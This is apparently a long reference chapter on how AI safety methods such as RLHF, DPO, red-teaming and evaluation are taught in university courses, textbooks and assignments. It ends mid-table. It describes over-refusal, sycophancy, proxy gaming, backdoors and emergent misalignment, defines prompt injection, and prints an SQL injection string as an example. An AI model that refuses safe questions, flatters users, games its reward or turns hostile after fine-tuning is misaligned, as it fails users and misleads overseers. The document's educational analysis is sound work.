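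Several people had more success when they asked for constraint satisfaction, a family of methods used to solve sudokus and schedule nurses' shifts, to be moved up from the optional list. One had searched paper titles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and found "constraint satisfaction" in 53 and "beam search", which the draft ranked higher, in one. The committee moved the topic to the tier below the core and raised the hours for search at that level from four to six. After one reviewer asked for more ethics and another for more on generative models, the committee added one core hour to cover both. It also included a learning outcome that mentioned ethics after a complaint that none of the 16 for machine learning did.

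So the committee added a topic when someone argued for it. ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, but nobody asked for alignment, red-teaming or learning from human feedback in the recorded comments. The published log covers only the major comments, so a smaller request may have gone unrecorded. CS2023 warns that AI will keep changing during the life of the document and tells those who teach it to consider whether new advances belong in their courses. In practice, this leaves the decision to lecturers until the next edition, which will arrive in the early 2030s if it follows the schedule of past editions.

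### Counting courses

The first surveys of what universities teach were about ethics in general. In 2020 Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 syllabi from university courses on technology ethics and found little agreement on what such a course should contain. Because every syllabus came from an ethics course, the study could not show how many computing students were taught any ethics. The same three researchers then examined 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses and 20 technical AI courses at American universities. The technical courses tended to cover ethics at the end, sometimes only if time allowed.

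In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei reviewed AI ethics syllabi and the literature on computing education. They argued that computer science departments were teaching ethics on their own terms and shutting out the humanities and social sciences. Their argument challenges the view that ethics teaching should consist mainly of techniques. For example, a student can learn from a red-teaming exercise how to find a failure, but not who should decide what counts as one.

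Muzny and colleagues were the first to count requirements on a large scale. They used software to collect programme pages from 569 American universities that produce 86% of US computer science graduates. About a third of the web links the software first proposed were wrong, so people checked the links, as well as the type of every programme before it went on the public map. By April 2026 the team had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 in January, and 89 minors. Complete requirements were available for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

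| Required course | AI majors (66) | AI minors (87) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics | 37.9% | 24.1% |

Machine learning was compulsory in 77% of the majors, about twice the share for ethics, which was compulsory in 25 majors (37.9%). Missing data can't change the comparison much. If all seven majors with incomplete pages required ethics, the share would be 44%, and if none did, it would be 34%. The share for minors is low partly because minors require few specific courses. Of the 87 minors, 59 name only one specific course and four name none, so in most of them a compulsory ethics course would have to replace the introduction to AI.

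Ethics is required in 37.9% of AI majors. Deep learning and language processing are each required in a similar share, so the figure does not by itself show that departments neglect ethics. It is also higher than the share of leading computer science programmes that required security in 2019, which was one in 24. But Muzny and colleagues counted specialist AI degrees, so a fairer comparison would be with cybersecurity degrees, all of which presumably require some security. Most practitioners took neither kind of degree. More than half of the 569 universities had no AI programme in April 2026, and the survey does not cover AI courses within ordinary computer science degrees.

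For tracing safety techniques, the categories matter more than the percentages. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses under headings such as computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning, with one for responsible or ethical AI and one for miscellaneous, but none for safety, alignment or evaluation. If a university requires its AI majors to take a course on red-teaming, that course is under responsible or ethical AI or under miscellaneous, and the published figures don't show it separately.

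Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, collected every computing syllabus they could find online from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions, 3,395 in all. In June 2025, two researchers read the syllabi for ethics content, including those for courses whose titles did not mention ethics. They found AI ethics in 75 courses, or 2.21%. Of those 75, 60% gave it one session, 20% gave it two, and 7% were entirely about AI ethics.

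The 2.21% is a share of all the courses in the collection, including many in which AI ethics would have no place, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that few students are taught the subject. If a degree has 45 courses and one compulsory course includes a session on AI ethics, every student gets the session, but the share of courses is still only 2.2%. It is more telling that the 75 courses came from just 22 universities, and that one private institution with a dedicated AI degree had no course that mentioned AI ethics in any form.

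Safety and robustness came up in 12 of the 75 courses (16%), compared with 42% for privacy and law, the most common theme. Mittal and colleagues define safety and robustness as including reliability, resistance to adversarial inputs and safe reinforcement learning. Eight courses dealt with concerns specific to generative AI, among them value misalignment and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. At most 20 of the 3,395 courses could therefore have taught a student something resembling AI safety, and fewer if the two groups overlap.

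### What an ethics requirement delivers

Courses that a survey would count as AI ethics can teach very different things. Suppose the insurance company's graduate had taken one of the 25 majors that require AI ethics. She might have spent the term on privacy law and theories of moral reasoning, written an essay on automated claims decisions, and still not known how to test a chatbot for leaks. Or she might have measured whether a claims model rejected some groups of customers more often than others, and argued in class about how large the gap should be before a company withdraws the model. This second course would have taught her an oversight tool and the decision it informs.

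Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) mapped six courses in detail in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* and found both types. Courses on fairness in machine learning and on ethics in language processing linked harms to specific technical components, such as the data or the way a model represents words. Courses with a stronger social critique often discussed harms at length without fully explaining the mechanisms behind them. The sample can't show how common each type is, because it is small and half of it comes from the AI programme at the researchers' own university. It does show that an "ethics" requirement in a degree's rules doesn't determine which type of course a student will take.

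The lack of an ethics requirement also doesn't show that a degree leaves out safety. Its machine learning course may teach careful evaluation, and a student may choose an optional course devoted to safety. Tan and colleagues have surveyed these optional courses separately.

Public syllabi are also a biased sample, and the bias is hard to correct. Fewer than half of India's top 100 engineering institutions published detailed course information on their official websites. Mittal and colleagues warn that their collection probably over-represents instructors who are comfortable posting their materials, and they do not claim it is representative. The true share would be lower than 2.21% if lecturers who care about ethics are also keener to publish, or higher if the institutions that publish nothing teach more of it, but nobody has the data to tell. American researchers have had similar trouble.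 For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) appealed for syllabi at a conference and online, got very few replies, and ended up with 24 from 16 institutions, mostly for graduate courses. Degree requirements are much less affected because universities have to tell students what they need to graduate. Muzny and colleagues' percentages are therefore the most reliable numbers available, although they give the least detail about course content.

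Public materials such as catalogues may also not fully reflect what happens in the classroom, as Zare and colleagues note. A lecturer may skip the last session on the list or add a topic that isn't listed, as happened with RLHF at Stanford. The lack of a requirement is therefore very weak evidence about whether students are learning a method this new. It does suggest that the students who are learning it were already interested, since those are the students optional material reaches.

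Syllabi are least informative about assessment. None of the 75 Indian courses documented an assessment devoted to AI ethics. The syllabi that mentioned assessment listed quizzes, projects or exams without describing their content, so some may well have included ethics questions. Reading lists were more informative. More than 90% of the courses named no book or article specific to AI ethics, and most relied on standard AI and machine learning textbooks.

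## How textbooks name and illustrate the methods

When a course relies on a standard AI or machine learning textbook, that book may contain most of what its students read about safety. Nobody seems to have audited these books for their coverage of safety. Security researchers have audited the textbooks in their own field, and their audits show what to look for.

### Audits of security in textbooks

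Almansoori and colleagues started with the 30 highest-ranked American research universities that offer a computer science degree. They dropped five that had no suitable systems course in C or C++ and collected the 13 textbooks that the other 25 used. A systems course explains how a running program uses memory, so it is a natural place to learn about buffer overflows. The team searched the books for five unsafe functions: `strcpy`, `strcat`, `gets`, `sprintf` and `system`. The first four can overflow a buffer, and `system` passes a command to the operating system. Of the five, `strcpy` was the most common, but only four books labelled it unsafe. Seven books warned about at least one of the functions, most often `gets`, which has no safe use.

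The table gives the results for five of the books. A call counts as unsafe unless the text it handles is a constant the programmer wrote into the code.

| Book | Universities using it | Warnings for every unsafe function used | Safer alternatives recommended, out of 4 | Unsafe calls in the book's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective* | 14 | Yes | 1 | strcpy, strcat, sprintf |
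| *The C Programming Language* | 9 | No | 0 | strcpy, strcat, sprintf |
| *Dive Into Systems* | 2 | Yes | 4 | strcpy |
| *C Programming: A Modern Approach* | 1 | No | 3 | strcpy, strcat, gets |
| *The Linux Programming Interface* | 1 | Yes | 3 | system |

Only four of the 13 books give a good account of overflows, but most of the 25 universities used one of them. *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective*, used by 14 of the universities, explains step by step how an overflow corrupts the return address and describes defences.

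The same authors kept using the functions they had warned about. One of their later examples copies a command line into a buffer with `strcpy`. The two buffers are the same size, so the program is safe as printed, but a student who enlarges the first buffer creates an overflow. *C Programming: A Modern Approach* calls `gets` in an example about macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands. In a book on Unix programming, an example about timing passes whatever the user typed straight to `system`. None of these examples was about security, so a student had no particular reason to think about attackers.

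Textbooks also need to explain safer alternatives. Almansoori and colleagues found only one book that shows how to use `strncpy` and `strncat` safely. The repair they suggest, `strncpy(buf, argv[1], 20)`, can leave out the terminating zero byte, as described earlier.

Database programming has a similar classic mistake. CS 161's *SQL Injection*, a chapter in the textbook for a dedicated security course, uses the example of a table called evals that stores ratings of courses. A careless programmer might build a query by pasting in whatever the user types:

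```
"SELECT rating FROM evals WHERE course = '" + typed + "'"
```

The query works as intended if the user types `cs161`. But typing `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every rating. The usual remedy is a parameterized query. The programmer writes `WHERE course = ?` and sends the typed text separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

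In *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, Taylor and Sakharkar (2019) examined seven database textbooks used at the top 50 American computer science programmes. Coverage of SQL injection ranged from nothing to a detailed treatment of defences. Two of the books presented injectable code as an example of how to write a query correctly.

The two audits suggest checking whether a textbook's author names the danger, warns students when they meet it, teaches a safer way, and uses that way in later examples. *Computer Systems: A Programmer's Perspective* does well on the first two checks, partly meets the third, and fails the fourth.

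The comparison below applies these checks to AI textbooks, along with the four earlier questions about labels, marks, visible failures and decisions to accept or block a model. It is an informal reading done for this reference, without a second rater. Some of the books are drafts that change every few months.

### The stated purpose of RLHF

Dan Jurafsky and James Martin publish drafts of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* free online, and the purpose they give for RLHF has changed between drafts. In the January 2025 draft, the chapter "Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning" introduced preference alignment, their term for methods such as RLHF and DPO, as "an important aspect of safety training" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

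By August the chapter was called "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute". Jurafsky and Martin now described the goal as improving a model's performance, both in general and on qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. The chapter still began with a list of harms and a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect the computer Hal. It covered only training, so it didn't teach students when or how anyone should disconnect a model.

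A new opening chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's August 2026 draft describes the goal of preference alignment as making a model less harmful and more helpful. They add that it can improve anything from dessert recipes to the avoidance of harmful responses. Their description is more accurate than "safety training", since the same calculation is used for both purposes.

Lambert presents RLHF as a capability tool in the passages cited here. He writes that it arose mainly to solve problems that are hard to specify, and he credits it with turning basic answers into "reliable, warm, and engaging" ones. His book is meant to help readers get jobs and start research projects. His slides for *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* list better format, better style and a better product as the improvements that came with ChatGPT.

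Xiao and Zhu, who wrote *Foundations of Large Language Models*, also have an alignment chapter in NiuTrans's free language-processing textbook. They call alignment a critical step in developing a language model, because initial training on text is not enough to achieve it. A practitioners' book from Manning introduces its chapter on RLHF, DPO and GRPO with a promise of outputs that better reflect human values, task expectations and reasoning. A model could improve on the last two of these aims without becoming safer.

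The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard general textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in 2020, two years before InstructGPT, so it doesn't cover the modern recipe for training language models. It does teach that a machine with a fixed objective is dangerous if the objective is wrong, and that it may be better to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to accept correction.

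Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a safety textbook for readers from many fields. It focuses mainly on how AI systems could cause harm and how people could prevent it, so it discusses training methods as possible sources of failure as well as possible remedies. It is the closest counterpart here to the CS 161 textbook and has the same limitation, since most of its readers were presumably already looking for a book about safety.

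### The worked examples

Students may remember an example long after they have forgotten the stated purpose. In the 2025 chapter, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference data with two pairs of answers, adapted from a public dataset. In one pair, a user has heard that garlic is a great natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink. The rejected answer is that it might be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses, but neither answer corrects the user. A model trained on many pairs like this could learn not to correct users' mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin use the example to show the data format and don't comment on this risk.

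The examples in the 2026 introduction are much better for teaching safety. In one, a parent who is going out asks the model to chat with their daughter while pretending to be them, and the preferred answer is a refusal. In another, a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer is that all processed, bottled foods in the US are called smoothies. This time Jurafsky and Martin tell readers that the preferred answer is false. They add that many preferred answers in such datasets are not very good, but that training seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

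The mathematics shows why a bad answer can still be a useful label. The authors teach a standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, which gives each answer a score r:

```
P(raters prefer A to B)  =  σ( r(A) − r(B) )
```

The reward model learns scores that make the raters' recorded choices probable. If it scores the ketchup answer 3 and the rejected answer 1, the difference of 2 means it predicts that raters will choose the ketchup answer 88% of the time. Scores of −7 and −9 give the same prediction. The reward model therefore can't learn from this comparison that both answers are unacceptable, and no particular score means "good enough to release".

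Some datasets do include ratings of single answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe a method in which raters score each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as honesty and correctness. Developers then turn these ratings into training pairs that record only which answer scored higher. A pair rated 1 and 0 then looks the same as a pair rated 4 and 3, even though the first winner was poor. For the insurance graduate, seven wins out of ten would look the same whether the losing answers were excellent or terrible.

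Lambert illustrates RLHF with pairs of answers that differ in style. In one pair, a user who is panicking about a presentation gets a blunt or a sympathetic answer. In the other, a user who wants to sleep better gets one plain sentence or a formatted plan. These examples make it easy to see what RLHF changes, but neither involves a user with bad intentions. Xiao and Zhu use an example in which raters rank four suggestions for living in a more environmentally friendly way. Suggestions such as cycling and buying local food are harmless, so the rater is choosing between acceptable answers.

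Russell and Norvig illustrate a human's power to stop a machine with a robot assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the expected value is +10. If it asks first, she will stop a bad booking. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and an approved booking is worth +30 on average, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 30 = +18.

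The robot does better by letting Harriet stop it, but only because it is unsure whether the booking is worth having and she is a good judge of that. If it already knew the booking was worth having, it would gain nothing by asking. If Harriet decided wrongly more than about 31% of the time, regardless of the booking's value, the robot would do better not to ask. Students who work through this example learn when oversight helps, which they could not learn from ranking answers about sleep, but they don't learn how to train a language model.

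### The failures students see

Reward over-optimization, in which the score rises while the answers get worse, is the failure that most needs explaining, because it comes from following the method correctly. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 chapter comes close to naming it by calling the reward model a "noisy surrogate" for a true reward. The chapter then introduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but justifies it by the danger that the model will forget what it learned earlier. That danger is real, but a student could understand it without realising that a rising score might be a warning sign.

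The August 2025 chapter has headings for the evaluation of preference-aligned models and the limitations of preference-based learning, but no text under either. Both sections were still empty in a later copy of the chapter, *Post-training*, which a 2026 course assigned as reading. The authors had revised the chapter in the meantime, for example by adding a logarithm missing from the penalty in one equation.

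The section on PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF and an essential part of the subject, was also unwritten, so it would be unfair to conclude that they thought limitations didn't matter. They had finished deriving DPO, and among its advantages they list keeping two models in memory instead of four and avoiding compute-heavy sampling during training. Anyone who studied this version learned how to run DPO and why it takes less memory and compute, but almost nothing about how to tell whether it had worked.

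The new introductory chapter of August 2026 covers much more. Jurafsky and Martin explain Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Their examples are translation and speech recognition scores, so students have to make the connection to reward models themselves. They also discuss sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with their mistakes, and cite a paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Jurafsky and Martin leave out this link between sycophancy and preference training.

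One of the chapter's exercises goes further than the text. Students ask a model a question, insist that its answer was wrong whether or not it was, and see whether it gives way. They then design a way to measure how often this happens. The exercise shows them a failure and makes them responsible for detecting it, which is good teaching of an oversight tool. The only thing missing is a decision about how often would be too often. (Jurafsky and Martin used Claude Opus 5 to suggest exercises for this draft, so a language model may have proposed this one.)

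Lambert warns about over-optimization most clearly of those who teach the full recipe. He raises it in his introduction and then gives it a chapter, with sections on proxy objectives and misalignment. Xiao and Zhu also discuss over-optimization, but as part of a discussion of how to improve reward models, for example by combining several. This treats the failure as an engineering problem to be solved with a better score. Students also need to know when to stop trusting the score and read the model's answers.

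Hendrycks puts failures first. He uses the term "proxy gaming" for systems that score well without doing what people wanted, and discusses it alongside deception and hidden backdoors. His readers should recognise reward over-optimization as one case of a general problem, but they may find it hard to spot in a real training run because he doesn't teach them how to carry one out.

### Space for evaluation and monitoring

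The page counts in Lambert's contents list give a rough idea of his priorities. In the February 2026 edition, over-optimization takes up seven pages and evaluation nine, compared with about 35 for the reinforcement learning algorithms, though algorithms would take more space in any technical book because they need equations and code. The section on misalignment begins on the last page of its chapter. The headings are more informative than the page counts. One section is called "How Labs Actually use Evaluations Internally to Improve Models", but no heading mentions red-teaming or monitoring.

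Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 chapter includes a method for evaluating supervised fine-tuning. Because training collections contain many similar tasks, they recommend grouping the tasks and holding back a whole group for testing. Otherwise a model might pass a test on one kind of task after training on 24 near-copies of it. The method measures capability, specifically whether a model can follow new instructions.

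Jurafsky and Martin also describe work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, who trained models on refusals to harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money. Mixing as few as 500 of these examples into a large training set made the models substantially less harmful. Bianchi and colleagues also found that too much of this training made models refuse safe questions that merely looked unsafe. Jurafsky and Martin leave out that finding, so students learn about the method's benefit but not this drawback.

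The 2026 introduction has about four pages on evaluation and about three on safety. Jurafsky and Martin cover contaminated test data, human and machine judges, and tests for toxic language and stereotypes. They mention red-teaming in one sentence. They come closest to monitoring when they advise that designers should always measure their models' psychological effects on users and should test any large change on people. A student could turn that advice into a release rule, but would have to choose the measure and the passing score.

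Another Manning textbook teaches evaluation before RLHF. Readers first learn to score whether a system's answers are relevant and faithful to its sources, and in the next chapter they use such scores as training rewards. This order gives them a good reason to think about measurement early, and the author says a central question is whether the scores work as training signals. But once a developer has trained a model to raise its faithfulness score, that score is much weaker evidence that the model is faithful, so the developer needs a separate test that was not used in training.

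Of the textbooks, Hendrycks's gives monitoring the most attention, treating it as one of the main areas of technical safety. He also measures reliability in nines, as engineers do. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and adding a third means cutting failures from ten in a thousand to one. The insurance graduate could have used this before release to decide how many wrong answers about claims per thousand her company could accept. Russell and Norvig's safety section also draws on engineering. It includes fault trees, which trace how small failures can combine into a large one, but it comes in the second-to-last chapter, so a course that runs out of time may not reach it.

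### The case for teaching the mechanism first

These authors have good reason to explain how a method works before discussing how it fails. A student can't understand reward over-optimization without knowing what a reward model is, and an early list of dangers might mean little to a reader who has never trained a model. Jurafsky and Martin start with simple models whose arithmetic students can work out by hand, and build up from there. Lambert argues that no book could give an exact recipe for every need, so he tries to teach the tools and the intuition behind them.

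Systems textbook writers could make the same case. Almansoori and colleagues accept that unsafe functions can keep an example simple and that more security material could overwhelm students in an already heavy course, but they still recommend warning students early and often. The two books with detailed security discussions partly support this advice. They explain how memory works and then present the overflow as an application that shows why it matters. Jurafsky and Martin could do much the same in a paragraph on the reward model and Goodhart's law.

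The security audits also show the risk of placing a warning later. Lecturers often assign selected chapters, so students may use an unsafe function in chapter 3 and never reach the warning in chapter 9. Lambert's book carries this risk. The outline in Lambert's *Lecture 2* puts over-optimization and evaluation under "Practical considerations", after the core training pipeline. In Manning's print edition, *Core training methods* describes that core as being about "the action of changing models". A reader who only wants to train a model could reasonably stop there. The warning in Lambert's introduction helps if the reader hasn't skipped it.

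The comparison with C programming has limits. A programmer can replace gets with fgets in one line, but RLHF has no such replacement. Making it safer takes extra work, such as holding out a test set, attacking the model, reading its answers and setting a pass mark, so an AI textbook needs more space to teach it. Copying a line with strcpy may also introduce a vulnerability, whereas a copied preference-training example has no error in its code but ends its evaluation at the win rate.

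The audits show that textbook authors can explain a danger well and still print examples that ignore it. An AI textbook with an excellent chapter on evaluation could have the same problem if every training example elsewhere in the book ended with a higher score. The audits don't show that better textbooks produce safer programmers. Almansoori and colleagues suggest that habits from textbooks may last into students' careers, but they did not test this.

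Improvements to a textbook may also take years to reach students. The University of Edinburgh's *Readings* page for its language-processing course assigns the August 2024 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's third edition, because chapters on the book's website can change without warning. That is sensible for a lecturer who needs stable section numbers, but students who use that list will not see the false ketchup answer or the sycophancy exercise unless a lecturer adds them.

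## Lectures, assignments and starter code

Students have to hand in assignments, whereas they can skip a textbook chapter without anyone noticing. They write a program, run it and report a number, and they keep the code after the course ends. The graduate at the insurance company started from a script like this, and she would have had to add any missing safety tests herself.

Marks also influence whether students use a tool they already have. *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes two trials of a plug-in that flags risky code as students type. Both research teams concluded that the plug-in worked better when instructors gave students an incentive to write secure code. Red-teaming may need a similar incentive, since students can attend a lecture on it and never try it.

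### Three versions of one assignment

CS336 is a Stanford course in which students build a language model from scratch, with very little code supplied. Its fifth and final assignment covers post-training. The first version's description was two lines long, both about teaching a model from human examples and judgements (Stanford University, 2024). In the 2025 version, mathematics was the required part and preference training was optional (Stanford University, 2025). The latest offering, in spring 2026, kept that arrangement.

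| Year | Title | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Alignment | Annotate instruction data; implement RLHF and apply it | None listed |
| 2025 | Alignment and Reasoning RL | Use SFT and reinforcement learning to train models to solve maths problems | "Safety alignment methods such as DPO" |
| 2026 | Alignment and Reasoning RL | Same as 2025 | Same as 2025 |

The lecture titles changed a year after the assignment did. In 2025 the lectures on SFT, RLHF and reinforcement learning still had "Alignment" in their titles. By 2026 their titles used "post-training" instead, and "alignment" remained only in the title of a lecture on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

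DeepSeek had released R1 about ten weeks before the 2025 course began, so the staff were teaching a method that people in the field had just started talking about. They kept the older material as a supplement. The supplement's data links lead to a folder named for spring 2024, which suggests that much of it came from the previous assignment.

### The required part

Stanford University's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) has students measure the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, on competition mathematics problems, then try to improve it in three ways. They first use SFT on worked solutions generated by R1. Next they use expert iteration, in which the model attempts each problem many times and is trained to imitate only its correct attempts. Finally, they use GRPO, which takes up most of the assignment.

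GRPO credits each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average. Here a group has eight answers by default, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The credit A for an answer is

```
A  =  ( r − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )
```

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 credit and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every part of an answer with positive credit more likely. If one of the two correct answers also insults the user, it still gets +1.7, and the insult becomes more likely along with the solution. If all eight answers are correct, each gets zero credit, so the model learns nothing from that question.

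The points listed for the problems add up to 66. Sixteen of them, almost a quarter, are for a leaderboard on which students compete for the highest accuracy after four hours of training on two processors. Students must also reach at least 15% accuracy with each of the first two methods and 25% with GRPO. None of the problems involves testing the model for harmful behaviour.

Students do learn to distrust a score. In the first problem, they read at least ten answers that the checking program rejected for their format and at least ten that had the right format but were marked wrong, and decide whether the model or the program made the mistake. A later problem teaches this better. The staff tell students that they chose a prompt with which accuracy climbs quickly during training. They also warn that the untrained model, given only the question, does about as well as a model trained for more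 than 100 steps with the chosen prompt. Students then compare the two prompts themselves, and those who do this properly will find that an impressive training curve can partly reflect a poor starting prompt.

Students also train without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The staff explain that leaving it out saved memory and did not affect performance in their experiments. That is reasonable when a program checks the answer to a math problem, but riskier with a reward model, where over-optimization is a greater danger. A student who later adapts her GRPO script to preference training would have to know to put the penalty back.

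### The optional part

Stanford University's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) is a much better introduction to oversight. Before doing any training, students test Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, on factual knowledge, school mathematics, the quality of its answers as a chatbot, and safety. For the safety test, they send the model a set of dangerous requests and use a second model to label each response safe or unsafe. They then read ten responses labelled unsafe and note any labels they disagree with.

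Next they fine-tune the model on example conversations, including some from the refusal-training work by Bianchi and colleagues, and repeat all four tests. They also red-team it by trying to get its help with three malicious tasks, and describe what they tried and how long it took. Finally they train it with DPO on pairs of answers that Anthropic collected from human raters. Anthropic deliberately let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and students look at a few examples of each and say whether they agree with the choices. They then test safety again and measure any loss of knowledge or mathematical ability, which is the "alignment tax" that Ouyang and colleagues wrote about.

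These exercises cover two of the steps the insurance graduate skipped. Problems devoted to the safety test or red-teaming make up 12 of the supplement's 61 points, and the evaluation after DPO also includes safety.

However, the supplement sets no minimum for the share of safe responses, while the required part sets minimums for accuracy. A student whose model helps with all three malicious tasks can still get full marks for describing them well. Grading this way makes sense for red-teaming, because students who lost marks for breaking their own model would have a reason to try less hard to break it. The safety test could have had a pass mark without causing that problem.

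Cost may also keep people away from the supplement. The staff estimate that its first training run takes 24 hours on an H100, a processor used to train AI models. That costs about $50 to $80 at the prices Stanford University listed in June 2025 for people following the course at home. The judge model also needs two processors with more than 80 gigabytes of memory each. The required part takes 52 hours, so a person with a limited budget who starts at the beginning will spend it on mathematics.

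The staff can defend this choice because correct answers to maths problems give students a clear signal that their code works, whereas a disappointing win rate might come from a bug, poor preference data or an odd judge. By 2025, a course on how to build a language model also needed to cover reasoning. As a result, though, students can pass an assignment with "alignment" in its title without seeing any human preference data.

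### The New York University adaptation

Other universities reuse assignments like this one. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts the required part of Stanford's assignment, with permission, and renames it "Reasoning RL". It leaves out the optional part on human preferences, which students can follow on Stanford's site.

The course staff don't seem to have singled out safety for removal. They also cut expert iteration, and they made the evaluation easier by supplying a script that Stanford students had to write themselves. They added a number puzzle, Countdown, and made the title more accurate. The course is called Building LLM Reasoners, so there is no particular reason it should cover preference training.

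Still, the adaptation shows how a course can lose its safety material without anyone objecting to it. Stanford made the safety tests optional in 2025, and a year later students at another university got an assignment without them. An instructor with less time or fewer processors will naturally copy the required part first. This is only one case, and an instructor elsewhere may have copied only the supplement.

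Greg Durrett, the NYU instructor, had taught alignment before, in a fall 2024 lecture at UT Austin. He defined it there as a "general class of methods for making LLMs produce useful output", and added on the slide that people sometimes break this down into helpfulness and harmlessness. Under that definition, safety is one part of being useful. Someone who thinks of alignment this way could replace preference training with mathematics and feel that little had changed.

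### How lecturers explain post-training

Other lecturers use similar definitions. Archit Sharma, who taught Stanford's 2024 lecture on the subject, also gave the 2026 lecture in CS224R, a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. On one slide, *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026) describes SFT as enabling a model to follow human intent and RLHF as aligning it with implicit human intent. These definitions describe well why the insurance company's chatbot became more pleasant. They are less helpful when a customer intends to get a neighbour's records, because the developer then wants the model not to follow that intent.

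Heintz (2026) begins *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden, with the point that modelling language is not the same as assisting users. He presents preference training as a way to improve both answers in general and safety. An Ohio State lecture, *Alignment of LLMs (Part 1)*, introduces RLHF by discussing the limitations of instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers). Both lecturers therefore present preference training first of all as the next step in making a model work.

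Lecture plans show how much time teachers leave for a technique's problems. Diyi Yang's 2026 lecture for CS224N, *Post-training*, has 75 minutes of planned material. She gives 25 minutes to DPO, 20 to RLHF and five to the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward modelling. Five minutes is enough to explain that a model can exploit its reward model, but hardly enough for students to look at examples. Some problems may come up elsewhere in the lecture, such as in the five minutes on human and AI feedback.

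A Virginia Tech seminar is an exception. *Post-training (cont'd)* (Vu, 2026), an ordinary lecture on post-training, includes an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. Researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4 model to write insecure code without warning users, and the model also became hostile to humans, offered harmful advice and glorified Nazis. Students who remember this have a good reason to check a model's general behaviour after fine-tuning it, even on routine material such as insurance claims.

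### What projects reward

*ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026), from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, gives students code that shows how to use post-training "to improve the performance" of a language model on two toy tasks, the first of which is answering questions. This teaches post-training as a way to improve capabilities, which seems reasonable for a first exercise with toy tasks.

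The default project in Stanford University's CS224R, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, is more ambitious. Students use DPO to improve a half-billion-parameter model's instruction following and mathematical reasoning. They also implement RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers to the same question. They then pick a further technique and test whether it improves performance. A student could pick one meant to make the model safer, but the specification emphasises raising the score.

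For example, in the student report *Curriculum and Augmented RL Fine-Tuning for Aligned Language Models*, Lyu trained a model on examples arranged in a deliberate order and had it choose among several candidate answers. Lyu reports a 95% win rate and concludes that the strategies make models "more aligned, informative, and concise". That may well be true, but a win rate measures alignment only as agreement with a judge's preferences. Lyu also suggests extending the approach to healthcare and policy, where a model that wins 95% of comparisons could still sometimes give dangerous advice.

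Students who design their own projects can choose subjects quite different from the default ones. Stanford University's *CS224R Final Projects* lists a custom project on red-teaming models for safety in conversations related to mental health, among default projects on subjects such as better training for reasoning. The student who chose the custom project had to come up with the safety topic independently.

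In Ohio State's *CSE 5525 (Spring 2026) Default Final Project* (2026), teams fine-tune a model with about a billion parameters on instructions, then train it with DPO. Each student gets $250 of computing credit. Teams must compare the model before and after DPO on four fixed test sets, which cover instruction following, safety, mathematics and coding. They must also look for new failures introduced by the preference training, checking for changes in refusals, losses in accuracy or variety, and weaknesses against hostile prompts.

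The marking supports this. A correct and well-analysed baseline earns about 70% of the grade. Teams earn the rest with extensions, which the instructors mark on correctness and insight and not on whether the model improved. They explicitly give credit for honest discussion of negative results. A team that finds its model refusing harmless questions therefore has something to write about, whereas a CS336 student chasing a place on the leaderboard has a problem to get rid of. (The Ohio State instructors were also working on a leaderboard, which may have changed the mood a little.)

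Some suggested extensions would make the earlier mathematics concrete. Teams can vary β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and plot how often the model refuses against how well it does other tasks, to see how one setting changes both safety and usefulness. They can also deliberately add errors to the preference labels and see how much damage these do.

The table applies the four questions from the start of this reference to the three assignments with the fullest instructions.

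| Question | CS336 required part, 2025 | CS336 optional part, 2025 | Ohio State project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
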